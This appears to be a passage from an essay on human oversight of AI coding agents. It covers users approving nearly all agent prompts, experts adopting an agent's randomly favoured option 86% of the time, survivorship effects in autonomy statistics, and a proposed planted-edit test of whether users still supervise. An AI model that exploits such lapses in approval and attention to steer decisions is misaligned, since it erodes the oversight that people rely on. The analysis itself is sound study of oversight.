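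Experienced users may also turn off approvals out of habit, because they have stopped reading them. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of prompts, and its August figure was 97%. Better models, less attentive users or a different way of counting could each account for the rise. Experts may go along with an agent too. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial in which 50 professional analysts worked with Claude Code on a statistical analysis. The agent favoured a randomly chosen option, and the analysts chose it 86% of the time. Such decisions often have more than one reasonable answer, so agreeing wasn't necessarily a mistake, but the result suggests that experts may leave more of the judgement to the agent than they realise.

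The figures could also change without anyone changing their behaviour. The study of autonomy covered people who had signed up after 19 September 2025 and came out five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These heavy users probably differ from people who tried the product a few times and left. If a quarter of new users skip approvals in half of their sessions, and the other, more cautious users do so in a tenth, the average is 20%. If everyone's habits stay the same but the cautious users are one-ninth as likely to reach 750 sessions, the average among those who do is 40%.

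Anthropic could test this last explanation by following the same people from their first session to their 750th. To separate skill from habit, it could plant a harmless but unwanted edit and compare how often new and experienced users notice it. Experienced users who have turned off approvals have found a better way to supervise if they catch the edit more often than new users do, and have mostly stopped supervising if they catch it less often.
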